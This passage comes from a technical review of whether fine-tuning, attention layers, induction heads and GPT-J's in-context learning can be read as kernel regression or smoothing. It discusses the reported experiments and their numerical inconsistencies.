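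Larger experiments show the same kind of change. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews work on modular addition, where small networks often fit the training data long before they answer new sums correctly. It cites Mohamadi and colleagues, who showed that networks can need many examples to generalise while their kernel is fixed, whereas networks that learn features need fewer. It also cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that the kernel changed substantially before test performance improved.

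### Fine-tuning with a kernel fixed after pretraining

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a new task. Because the starting weights are not random, a kernel computed from them already reflects what the model learned from text. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked whether this kernel stays fixed enough to describe fine-tuning. Their paper is the clearest instance of the claim that a language model is a kernel machine on fixed features, with the fine-tuning data as its stored examples.

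The researchers used RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights that fills in missing words. The 14 tasks included judging sentiment, classifying questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they drew five small training sets with 16 or 64 examples per label. They fine-tuned the model on each set and separately fitted a kernel machine to the same examples, using the pretrained model's tangent kernel.

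The kernel matched fine-tuning much more closely when the tasks were written as prompts. A film review followed by "It was" and a blank turns sentiment analysis into the word-filling task that RoBERTa was pretrained on, with "great" and "terrible" as the possible labels. Without a prompt, researchers add a new output layer instead. In a comparison on six tasks, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points short of fine-tuning without prompts, on tasks where it fell only 3 points short with prompts. Consistent with this, Malladi and colleagues prove that if a pretrained network comes ever closer to solving the prompted task as its width grows, fine-tuning needs only a small change and the kernel stays nearly fixed.

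The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four tasks, with prompts and training by plain gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per label | Fixed kernel, 16 per label | Fine-tuning, 64 per label | Fixed kernel, 64 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, two labels (RTE) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| The same question, three labels (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
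| Type of question, six labels (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

By Malladi and colleagues' count, the kernel consistently reached at least 90 per cent of the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. Fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy in a different way, so they made two further checks. The first replaced the fine-tuned model with a linear approximation around the pretrained weights, which had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The second compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning, and allowed an average relative distance of up to 2.0. Eight tasks passed all three tests. They say they set the thresholds by hand. The thresholds are lenient, because half of the improvement can be missing and a relative distance of 1 already means a change as large as the original kernel score.

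They blame several of the failures on poor prompts. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and on SNLI the label word "Maybe" produced ungrammatical sentences. However, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel widened with more data on five of the six sentence-pair tasks, as expected if more data led to more feature learning. Some of these changes are small compared with the variation between training sets, and on TREC the gap narrowed.

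On AG News, a topic-classification task, the kernel matched the accuracy of fine-tuning with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, but the fine-tuned model failed the linearity check. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the best-performing learning rate was too large for the kernel description to hold. Their kernel for Adam covers only early training, and they cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general when it trains on large batches.

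### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which are more than 60 times the size of RoBERTa-base. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The kernel's magnitude changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies features the model already had.

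However, a kernel can change meaningfully even when its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stays close to 1. In the two-layer example, the initial and final kernels have a cosine similarity of 0.988 on the three stored inputs, even though training doubled the relative weight of the useful coordinate. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, Wang and colleagues' theorem allows an error term of about 14 per cent of the kernel's overall size.

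Wang and colleagues also tested the kernel by using it to select fine-tuning data. Starting from 1,000 examples in a specialised field such as medicine or law, they chose 9,000 more from a general collection of 1.8 million. They first shortlisted candidates by finding nearest neighbours among the model's internal vectors, then picked those with the highest average kernel score. Fine-tuning on the combined data raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the specialised examples alone. Randomly chosen general data also helped, so the kernel accounts for only part of the gain, but they report that their method outperformed random selection and other selection methods.

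In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) argue that much earlier work assumed fine-tuning was nearly linear without measuring how close to linear it was. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. On SST-2, the divergence between the tuned model's predictions and those of its linear approximation fell from 0.540 without a penalty to 0.433 at a strength of 10, while accuracy fell only from 91.6 to 91.2 per cent. For a choice between two labels, 0.54 is roughly the divergence between a 96 per cent confident prediction and an even split, so ordinary fine-tuning was not close to linear here. A weak penalty of 0.1 raised the divergence to 0.578. The experiment shows that a strong enough penalty can bring fine-tuning closer to the kernel description, a weaker claim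 than the paper's title suggests.

They also used the kernel to predict results before training. From 32 examples, they computed its condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. For one choice of trainable layers, this number ranked four datasets in the same order as their final test loss. This is weak evidence, because there were only four datasets and they differed in difficulty. On IMDb film reviews, changing which weights were trained took the condition number from 5,899 to about 10, while accuracy stayed at 89.5 per cent. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair, because a constant in the formula should change with the number and kind of weights.

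A more modest approach uses the kernel to predict only the next training step and recomputes the kernel at each step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this to models that refuse harmless requests, and analyses only the first token of the answer to keep the analysis manageable. The formula is accurate for small steps even if the kernel later changes, but longer forecasts require the influences between examples to persist. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites experiments by Ren and Sutherland in which the relative influence of one example on others remained roughly stable during fine-tuning.

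### Evidence that would make the sum an explanation

An explanation in terms of training examples should let us predict what happens when those examples change, but the exact sum alone does not. In the doubling example, (3, 6) contributes 6.43 of the answer 10. If a researcher removes it and retrains, the answer is still 10 because the other two examples contribute more. An example's term in the sum measures its contribution in one training run alongside the others, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen without it.

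A researcher can use a fixed kernel to predict how a network would answer if some training examples were removed, by refitting the coefficients without those examples instead of retraining the network. These predictions would be strong evidence for the kernel model if they matched the retrained network's answers to individual queries, including its wrong answers. Matching average accuracy is weaker evidence, since two models can be right equally often on different questions.

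Eichin and colleagues tested their scores by removing weights rather than training examples. They kept the highest-scoring weights of a small image classifier and set the rest to zero, leaving the output layer unchanged. With 70 to 99 per cent of the weights removed, the classifier's accuracy was comparable to that of one pruned by an established method that retrains the network as it removes weights. The scores therefore helped identify which weights mattered, but removing training examples would test the kernel account more directly.

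*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) points to another test, this one of the kernel's symmetry. If training on example A shifts the answer to B, training on B should shift the answer to A by the same amount, after adjusting for the size of the errors. Researchers can check this by fine-tuning on one example at a time. The symmetry holds in any differentiable model for a single small step of plain gradient descent, so the test is informative only over many steps. It also requires plain gradient descent, because the kernel that Malladi and colleagues derive for early training with Adam is not symmetric.

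Even if the kernel description of fine-tuning passed all these tests, it would not explain pretraining. In the RoBERTa experiments, both the starting model and the kernel came from a network already trained on large amounts of text. A comparable result for pretraining would require a kernel measured early in pretraining to predict the model's behaviour at the end.

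## One attention layer as a smoother over the prompt

The evidence is stronger for smoothing over the prompt than over the training set. In small transformers trained from scratch, researchers can prove that an attention layer comes to average the labels in its prompt, weighted by similarity, and they can compare the trained weights with the proof.

### Learning the nearest-neighbour rule

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that a single softmax attention layer can learn the 1-NN rule. In the simplest version of their setting, each training prompt contains N random points on a sphere, each with a random label of +1 or −1, and an unlabelled query point. The correct answer is the label of the point closest to the query.

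The researchers simplify the layer so that it can only average labels, and they train only the matrix that compares the query with the stored points. The query's own token has a 0 in place of a label, so they initialise the matrix with a strong penalty on attending to that token and set all other entries to zero. If the penalty is strong enough and the prompt is long enough, gradient descent brings the loss to zero.

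The proof relies on symmetry. No direction on the sphere is special and the labels carry no pattern, so each training step can only stretch all directions equally. The whole matrix therefore reduces to two numbers, a and b, and the layer's answer to a query x is

ŷ = Σ yᵢ exp(a xᵢ·x) / (Σ exp(a xᵢ·x) + exp(a − b))

On a unit sphere this is a Gaussian smoother with a bandwidth of 1/√a, apart from the last term, which comes from the query's own token. Li and colleagues show that a and b both grow without limit and that b stays larger than a. The last term then becomes negligible and the bandwidth shrinks to zero, which turns the smoother into the 1-NN rule.

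Suppose three stored points have dot products of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 with the query, and labels +1, −1 and −1. If we ignore the last term, the answer is −0.22 when a = 1, because the two negative labels together outweigh the nearest point's positive label. When a = 50, the answer is 0.99, close to the nearest point's label.

The trained layer also behaves like 1-NN on prompts drawn from a different distribution than the training prompts, provided the points stay on the sphere, the labels are bounded and the nearest point is clearly closer than any point with a different label. In experiments with 16 to 64 stored points, the layer learned the rule even from random starting weights. However, the training target was the 1-NN answer itself, so the theorem does not show that training attention to predict text would lead to the same rule.

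The result does not extend to voting among several neighbours. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that, for majority votes among K neighbours with K odd and at least 3, a one-layer transformer with any fixed weights gives the wrong answer on some prompt with well-separated points. In the example above, a sharp kernel predicts the nearest point's label, +1, although a vote among the three points gives −1. A flat kernel correctly predicts −1, but in a longer prompt it would let distant points outvote the nearest three.

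The same layer cannot solve the problem in a single smoothing step, but it can if it repeats the step to generate K − 1 intermediate tokens before answering. At each step it finds one neighbour, adds that neighbour's label to a running total and records its position so that the next step skips it. Wu and Cao prove that gradient descent can find this procedure in a simplified training setup.

### A bandwidth learned from the training tasks

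A narrow kernel fits the noise in the labels, while a wide one smooths out real variation in the function. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* shows how training balances these two errors. Each prompt contains n noisy examples of a new function, and the loss measures how well one softmax layer predicts the function's value at a query.

The theorem covers linear functions and functions made of two linear pieces, with inputs on a sphere or a stretched version of one. It shows that the best value of a, the scale that multiplies the dot products, grows with nL²/s², where n is the number of examples in the prompt, L is the functions' Lipschitz constant (the steepest rate at which they change), and s² is the variance of the label noise. The kernel should therefore be narrow when functions change quickly or examples are plentiful, and wide when labels are noisy.

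The best scale depends only weakly on the functions' steepness, L, when the number of dimensions, d, is large. For two-piece functions, it lies between constant multiples of (nL²/s²)^(1/(d+2)) and (nL²/s²)^(2/(d+2)). In five dimensions, making the functions ten times steeper multiplies these bounds by about 1.9 and 3.7.

The proof bounds the loss from above and below at each scale. If the scale is too small, distant labels cause a large error, and if it is too large, too much noise remains, so the loss is lowest in between. The proof identifies the best weights but doesn't show that training reaches them. In experiments, however, the learned scale changed with steepness, noise and prompt length as predicted.

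The bandwidth adapts during training and is then fixed in the layer's weights. Collins and colleagues trained layers on different functions and tested them on cosine functions with L = 1. A layer trained on linear functions with the same L did well, while layers trained on cosines with L = 0.1 or L = 10 did much worse. The layer had learned little about the functions beyond how quickly labels change with distance.

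Training can also adapt the kernel to the directions that matter. If the labels are linear functions of only a few directions in the input space, the best kernel ignores the rest, as a good kernel for the doubling example would ignore the irrelevant second number. The proof requires either noiseless labels or prompts with only two examples, and it restricts the size of the weights. In experiments with noise and 50 examples per prompt, softmax attention still recovered the two relevant directions out of ten, including when the labels were quadratic or cosine functions.

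### Induction heads as soft context matching

A Markov chain of order k is closer to text than points on a sphere are. It is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the previous k tokens. If every sequence has its own probabilities, a model must estimate them from the prompt.

The usual explanation of how transformers do this is the induction head, a circuit of two attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies the token that followed it. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that the circuit can also use partial matches. In the paper's construction, the first layer copies the previous k tokens into the vector at each position. The second layer compares the last k tokens of the prompt with the k tokens before each earlier position. If the two contexts agree in r places, that position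 receives a weight proportional to e^(βr), and the circuit uses these weights to average the tokens at the earlier positions. The circuit is therefore a kernel smoother that stores contexts as inputs and the tokens that followed them as labels.

Take k = 2, β = 2 and the sequence A B C B A C B A B. The last two tokens are A B, and the prompt offers seven stored examples:

| Two preceding tokens | Next token | Places matched with A B | Weight before normalising |
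|---|---|---|---|
| A B | C | 2 | 54.6 |
| B C | B | 0 | 1 |
| C B | A | 1 | 7.4 |
| B A | C | 0 | 1 |
| A C | B | 1 | 7.4 |
| C B | A | 1 | 7.4 |
| B A | B | 0 | 1 |

The single two-token match outweighs the three one-token matches combined, so the circuit gives C a probability of 0.70, A 0.19 and B 0.12. With β = 0, it would ignore context and return the overall frequencies, which favour B. As β grows, it approaches counting only exact matches and C's probability approaches 1, which is too high for a single observation.

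N-gram models have similar safeguards. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing mixes predictions from contexts of different lengths in fixed proportions. In the circuit, the proportions depend on how many matches the prompt contains, so the prediction relies on partial matches when no exact match exists. The circuit also uses matches with gaps, such as A C for A B.

A special token at the start of the sequence provides a second safeguard. The circuit treats it as an extra stored example whose label is spread evenly over the vocabulary, which has the same effect as adding pseudo-counts, imaginary observations of each token. With strict matching and one pseudo-count per token, C gets a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 3) = 0.5, and A and B get 0.25 each.

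D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with k = 2 and five tokens, and measured how far their predictions were from the true probabilities. In one task, the probabilities for each context were drawn independently, so one context contained no information about another, and the best possible method is to add a pseudo-count to each exact count. The trained models did nearly as well as this method with or without a start token. Without one, they did much better than strict counting on short sequences.

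In another task, contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations. The trained models beat every fixed pseudo-count method tested, but those methods use only exact matches, so they were weak baselines here. The hand-built circuit provided stronger evidence by matching a standard transformer with feed-forward layers, despite having just two trainable numbers. The trained models' attention also followed the predicted pattern, copying in the first layer and soft matching in the second. The learned weights favoured a match on the most recent token, the informative one in this task. It is not known whether these weights are the best possible.

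### What a local average gets wrong

A smoother cannot follow a trend because it fits a constant for each query, and a constant has no slope. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, explain this by treating softmax attention as a least-squares problem that the layer solves separately for each query. The layer finds the constant c that minimises Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − c)², where yᵢ is the value of example i and wᵢ is its kernel score. The solution is the weighted average of the values.

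This explains the edge problem in the doubling example, where the Gaussian smoother with bandwidth 1 gave 5.84 instead of 10. The smoother can also be wrong between stored points. At the query 2.5, it gives 4.53 instead of 5 because two of the three stored inputs lie below the query. On a slope, neighbours' errors cancel only if the neighbours are balanced on both sides of the query. A model predicting the next token may often be at the edge of its data.

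The standard remedy is to fit a line instead of a constant, as in the locally weighted regression behind test-time training. Local linear attention minimises Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − c − m(xᵢ − x))², plus an optional penalty on the slope m, and returns c. Without the penalty, it predicts 10 at the query 5 for any bandwidth, because the three points lie exactly on a line. With bandwidth 1, its effective weights on the labels 2, 4 and 6 are about −0.11, −1.77 and 2.89. Two of these weights are negative, so the method is not a kernel smoother.

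Zuo and colleagues also compare how fast the errors shrink as n, the number of stored examples, grows. A single straight line fitted to all the data never converges to the true function if that function is curved. If the function is steep at the edge of the data, the smoother's average squared error shrinks no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), whereas the local linear fit achieves n^(−4/(d+4)). In ten dimensions, a hundredfold increase in examples shrinks these two terms by factors of about 2.9 and 3.7, so the correction helps, but both methods still need a great deal of data in high dimensions.

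Local linear attention is a proposed replacement for softmax attention that requires extra computation at each query. It can produce negative weights, which an ordinary softmax layer cannot.

### Kernels that ignore distant tokens

Softmax gives every visible token some weight, however irrelevant. If one relevant token scores 5 points higher than each of the others, it receives 70 per cent of the weight among 64 tokens, but only 13 per cent among 1,024. A kernel with a cut-off avoids this dilution by giving no weight to tokens beyond a certain distance.

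*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that several alternatives to softmax are smoothers with compact kernels. One of them, sparsemax, corresponds to the Epanechnikov kernel, which is proportional to 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/h² within a bandwidth h and zero beyond it. Sparsemax sets h separately for each query from the similarity scores, so the bandwidth can vary within a prompt.

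They tested the kernels in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer designed to use a kernel smoother as its attention. Models with one or eight layers predicted the text of simple children's stories better with kernels that had a cut-off and an adaptive bandwidth than with the Gaussian kernel. With 12 layers, most kernels did about equally well.

The Gaussian and sparsemax versions also performed similarly on RegBench, a test in which a model sees strings from an invented language and must continue them. After training on 1,000 examples, the Gaussian version chose a permissible next token 93.9 per cent of the time and sparsemax 94.2 per cent. Weighting the 16 nearest neighbours equally gave only 84.6 per cent, and more training barely helped. On this test, weighting neighbours by closeness mattered much more than the exact shape of the kernel.

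The kernel's shape mattered more on sequences longer than those in training. On a recall task with sequences 16 times longer, a smooth kernel with a cut-off gave the exact answer in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for a Gaussian kernel restricted to the 32 nearest neighbours. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, so the benefit for large language models is unknown.

### What depth and feed-forward layers add

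The proofs by Li and colleagues and by Collins and colleagues cover a single layer that receives the original inputs and labels. Collins and colleagues say that several layers are hard to analyse because the inputs change from one layer to the next. The induction head depends on this change, since its second layer can compare contexts only because the first layer has assembled them.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, introduced RegBench and found that none of ten architectures performed non-trivially on it with a single layer. Transformers kept improving as layers were added. In an eight-layer model, attention in the second and third layers focused on the previous token, and attention in the fifth focused on tokens that had followed the same two-token context. The fifth layer's attention did not focus on tokens produced by the same hidden state of the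 process that generated the language, which it might have done if the model had inferred that process. However, a separate test recovered some information about those states from the model's internal vectors, so the model may do more than match short contexts.

Feed-forward layers can combine the results of such matching in ways that averaging cannot. Akyürek and colleagues compared a 12-layer transformer's predictions with those of simpler models, using a distance from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1. The transformer was 0.21 from a model that counts three-token sequences, but only 0.16 from a small feed-forward network that learns how to combine the frequencies of one-, two- and three-token sequences. Two transformers trained from different random starting points differed by 0.11, so the feed-forward network is a fairly close approximation. The transformer was much further from the true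 probabilities of the language, at 0.36.

Matching contexts also helps with natural text. Akyürek and colleagues took a transformer with 340 million parameters and added attention heads with fixed weights, which average over exact matches of one, two or three tokens. Perplexity fell from 16.96 to 15.82. The ordinary transformer had evidently not learned to use these matches fully, though its attention layers could in principle have done so.

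## In-context learning in GPT-J read as kernel regression

Most of the models in those proofs and experiments were small and trained on artificial tasks. GPT-J has six billion weights and learned from ordinary text, so nothing in its training explicitly required it to average labels. In *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that it still answers prompts containing demonstrations in roughly that way. The paper, which first circulated in 2023, combines a theorem about an ideal predictor with measurements on GPT-J. The theorem does not assume attention or any particular network, so the claim about GPT-J depends on the measurements.

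### Inferring the task from the prompt

Han and colleagues build on a Bayesian framework described in a Stanford AI Lab blog post. In that framework, pretraining text contains many tasks, and demonstrations help the model identify which one to perform.

The theorem assumes that a hidden Markov model generates the text. The model's current hidden state sets the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Each task has its own starting state, and the pretraining text mixes sequences from all of them. One starting state might lead to film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", and another to questions followed by their topics.

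The theorem also needs informative delimiters, such as line breaks between demonstrations. After each demonstration, the process must produce a delimiter with probability at least ε_d and return to the task's starting state with probability at least ε_r. This makes the demonstrations nearly independent.

Finally, the tasks must be distinguishable. On average, each demonstration must raise the log-likelihood of the true task relative to any other by at least ε_KL, and this gain must exceed the possible loss at the delimiter, ln(1/(ε_d ε_r)). If ε_KL = 1 and both delimiter probabilities are 0.9, the guaranteed net gain is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 per demonstration. Ignoring random variation, ten demonstrations then multiply the odds in favour of the true task by about 2,700. If both probabilities are 0.5, the possible loss is 1.39, which exceeds ε_KL, so a net gain is no longer guaranteed.

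### The kernel and the theorem

For each input x, the matrix T_x lists the probability of each hidden state after x, given each possible state before x. Suppose a review leaves the sentiment task in one state with probability 0.9 and in another with probability 0.1. If the next token is "positive" with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.1 in the second, the overall probability of "positive" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

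The kernel compares these matrices:

K(x, x′) = vec(T_x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ vec(T_x′)

Here vec lists a matrix's entries as one vector, and Σ is the average of vec(T_x)vec(T_x)ᵀ over inputs from the pretraining distribution. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for entries that are usually large or usually vary together. Two inputs can have a high score without sharing a word if they affect the hidden state similarly.

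Let e(y) be a vector with a 1 in the position of label y and 0 elsewhere. The theorem compares the Bayesian prediction with the estimate

ŷ = Σ e(yᵢ) K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, each entry of ŷ lies within roughly the following distance of the Bayesian probability:

√(ln(4m/δ)/n) + η²ε_θ

There are n demonstrations and m possible labels. The number η limits the size of T_x, and ε_θ measures how far Σ⁻¹ for the pretraining text differs from the same matrix for the task in the prompt. A further error term, from uncertainty about the task, shrinks exponentially as n grows. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second, so the estimate can stay wrong if the task's inputs are unusual for the pretraining text. Han and colleagues use the theory to explain why representative demonstrations help, why the output format matters, and why retrieving similar demonstrations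 improves accuracy.

### How the proof works

The first half of the proof treats the task as known and initially computes Σ from that task's own inputs. Averaging over random demonstrations gives

E[K(x, xᵢ) vec(T_xᵢ)ᵀ] = vec(T_x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ E[vec(T_xᵢ) vec(T_xᵢ)ᵀ] = vec(T_x)ᵀ

because the last expectation is Σ itself, which cancels Σ⁻¹. The kernel-weighted average of the demonstrations' matrices therefore reproduces the query's matrix. A label's probability is a linear function of T_x, as in the 0.73 example, so the same weights turn the demonstrations' label probabilities into the query's:

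E[K(x, xᵢ) P(Y | xᵢ)] = P(Y | x)

The prompt contains sampled labels instead of these probabilities, but the sampling errors average out as n grows. Using the pretraining Σ instead of the task's Σ adds an error of η²ε_θ.

This argument divides the weighted sum of labels by n, whereas the theorem divides it by the sum of the kernel scores. The two agree in the limit. Summing the last equation over all possible labels Y gives E[K(x, xᵢ)] = 1, because the probabilities on both sides sum to one. With many demonstrations, the sum of the scores is therefore close to n, apart from the error due to the mismatch in Σ.

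The second half removes the assumption that the predictor knows the task. Each demonstration adds more evidence for the true task than the delimiter can remove, so the probability of every other task falls exponentially as demonstrations are added. The Bayesian prediction and the kernel estimate therefore both approach the prediction for the true task alone.

### Closer to least squares than to a local average

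The estimate has the form of the Nadaraya-Watson formula, but it is not a kernel smoother because its kernel scores can be negative. If Σ came from the prompt's demonstrations instead of the pretraining text, dividing by n would give exactly the least-squares fit on the features vec(T_x).

The doubling example shows the difference. Represent each input x by the vector (1, x), where the constant 1 plays the part of the probabilities that sum to one. If we compute Σ from the stored inputs 1, 2 and 3, their kernel scores with the query 5 are −3.5, 1 and 5.5. These average exactly one, so both ways of normalising give the same answer:

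(−3.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 5.5 × 6) / 3 = 10

The estimator extrapolates along the line and gives the stored input 1 a negative weight. The theorem is therefore better evidence for regression on suitable features than for smoothing over nearby examples.

Scores of this size also affect the error bound. The proof uses a form of Hoeffding's inequality that assumes each term varies within a range of width one, but the kernel scores may vary more. If their range is wider but still bounded, the error still shrinks like 1/√n, with a larger constant. Even if the scores stay within a range of width one, it takes about 500 demonstrations to bring the bound's first term down to 0.1 with two labels and δ = 0.05. Few prompts contain that many, so the theorem describes the limit of many demonstrations and gives only a weak guarantee for ordinary few-shot prompts.

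Han and colleagues connect the theorem to a transformer by comparing keys with vec(T_xᵢ) and values with labels. Softmax attention, however, cannot produce negative weights. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) study the limit of long prompts, where this difference matters less. For example, if the stored inputs follow a standard normal distribution, weighting each x by exp(qx) moves their average from 0 to q. Labels equal to 2x then average 2q, which is what linear regression would predict.

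This does not contradict the rule that a smoother's predictions stay within the range of its labels, because an infinite Gaussian sample has no largest label. The result depends on long prompts and Gaussian inputs, and a prompt with a few labelled film reviews meets neither condition.

### Looking for the kernel in GPT-J's attention

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. Han and colleagues averaged its attention over prompts from SST-2, a sentiment task, and found it concentrated on the last few tokens of the query (especially in the first three layers), the first tokens of the prompt, and the label tokens of the demonstrations. Earlier studies had reported the first two patterns. A model would have to attend to the label tokens if it averaged labels.

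They then tested whether any single head's attention could predict GPT-J's answer. For each demonstration, they took the head's largest attention weight on any token, including the label. They added up these weights by label and predicted the label with the largest total. If a head gives weights of 0.05 to a positive review and 0.02 to each of two negative ones, the prediction is "positive", with 56 per cent of the weight.

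Several heads in adjacent middle layers reproduced GPT-J's SST-2 answers well, with the best matching 89.2 per cent of them. Han and colleagues conclude that some components of the model implement kernel regression, and that later layers may only pass on the result.

They repeated the test on five other tasks. Rotten Tomatoes also consists of film reviews. Three tasks involve detecting hateful, ironic or offensive tweets, and MNLI involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives percentages from the paper's summary tables. A match means the reconstruction gave the same answer as GPT-J, right or wrong.

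| Task | Match, best head for the task | Match, one head for all tasks | GPT-J's accuracy | Accuracy of the task's best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 83.6 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Hateful tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 |
| Ironic tweets | 73.2 | 64.2 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
| Offensive tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 62.8 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 97.4 |

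Han and colleagues also ran kernel regression using two sentence encoders, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. Accuracy on SST-2 was only 50.3 and 52.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 for the best head. General similarity between sentences was almost useless on this task, while GPT-J's measure of similarity worked well. The encoders did slightly better than the head on offensive tweets, at 58.8 and 59.7 per cent.

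To find out which inputs the heads treat as similar, the researchers gave GPT-J each input alone, recorded its next-token probabilities, and scored each pair of inputs by the dot product of their distributions. With two possible tokens, distributions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) score 0.62, while (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) score 0.32. The heads whose attention correlated most with this score were largely those that best reconstructed GPT-J's answers. The correlations were not high, which Han and colleagues attribute to information lost in going from T_x to next-token probabilities.

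They also tested whether the necessary information is available at the positions the attention heads attend to. They used ridge regression to try to predict each demonstration's label from the value vectors, and GPT-J's most likely next token for that demonstration's input from the key vectors. Both predictions were generally most accurate at the position that received the most attention. The kernel regression account requires this, but a network can hold information at a position without using it to answer.

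### How much the matches prove

Selecting the best of 448 heads after seeing the results inflates the score, but luck alone could not produce a match of 89 per cent. If the heads' predictions were independent random choices between two equally likely labels on 1,000 prompts, the best head would match about 55 per cent of the time. Using one head for all tasks is a stricter test and gives results up to 12 points lower, though Han and colleagues chose that head for its average match on the same tasks.

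A more serious problem is that five of the six tasks have only two labels, and GPT-J was right only 52 to 54 per cent of the time on the three tweet tasks. If it answered "not hateful" for three quarters of the tweets, a program that always gave that answer would match it 75 per cent of the time. A head could match it about as often by following the more common label in the prompt. The table of matches does not include such baselines, so it is unclear how much of the 73 to 77 per cent reflects similarity between the query and individual demonstrations.

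Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For SST-2, the prose gives the best head a match of 89.2 per cent and an accuracy of 86.4, while the tables give 86.4 and 78.9. The match and accuracy tables also show the same results for hateful tweets as for offensive tweets, under both choices of head. GPT-J's own accuracy differs between the two, so a copying error seems likely.

The MNLI figures cannot all describe the same head on the same examples. If GPT-J is right 38.3 per cent of the time and the head is right 97.4 per cent of the time, both can be right on at most 38.3 per cent of examples and both wrong on at most 2.6 per cent. They could therefore match on at most 40.9 per cent of examples, but the reported match is 62.8 per cent. The head shared across tasks has the same problem, since its MNLI accuracy of 80.8 per cent allows a match of at most 57.5 per cent and the reported match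 is 62.2 per cent. Han and colleagues count the heads' accuracy as evidence that the kernels are valid, but the MNLI results should not count as evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy.

Even with clean numbers, a match between kernel regression and GPT-J's output would only be a correlation. Suppose GPT-J recognises a positive review from its pretraining, without help from the demonstrations. The query's vector would then already contain the answer by a middle layer, and a head might attend to label tokens that agree with it. Averaging the labels with that head's attention would give the same output as the model, even though the averaging did not cause that output.

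The measure also replaces the head's value vectors with the labels and ignores the other heads, so it does not show that the head's actual output pushes the final answer in the reconstructed direction. Han and colleagues leave the effects of demonstration order and altered labels as open problems.

### Intervening on the label tokens

An intervention can distinguish between these possibilities by changing part of the computation and measuring the effect on the answer. In 2023, Lean Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL in *Label Words are Anchors*. They hypothesized that information about each demonstration collects at its label token in the early layers, then moves from the label tokens to the end of the prompt in the later layers.

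Blocking the label tokens from attending to the text before them changed the models' answers far more in the first five layers than in the last five. It also had a far larger effect than isolating randomly chosen other words. So the models rely on information gathered at the label tokens in early layers. A smoother over the prompt would need to gather this information before it could compare the query with each demonstration.

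For the second step, Wang and colleagues measured how well attention from the end of the prompt to each label token predicted the model's answer. It predicted the answer strongly in the later layers, but this is again a correlation. The blocking experiment therefore supports the gathering of information more directly than it supports the averaging of labels.

Hakaze Cho and colleagues proposed a fuller circuit in 2024, in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. The model first encodes each input text, then merges the encoding of each demonstration with its label token. It then finds the merged vectors that resemble the query and copies them to the query's position. Disabling these steps severely reduced accuracy, which suggests that much of the model's in-context learning depends on this circuit. The researchers also found other mechanisms that solve the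 same tasks in parallel.

The last step of this circuit is close to a kernel smoother in a learned feature space, but the copied vectors contain more than labels, and later layers can transform them before the model answers. A direct test of label averaging would be to shift a known amount of a head's attention from the positive demonstrations to the negative ones and check whether the answer changes as the weighted average predicts.

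### Building the smoother into a tabular model

Engineers can also require a model's final step to be a weighted average and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, did this with TabICL, a transformer for tables instead of text. Its prompt is a table of labelled rows, such as patients with and without diabetes, and it predicts the label of a new row.

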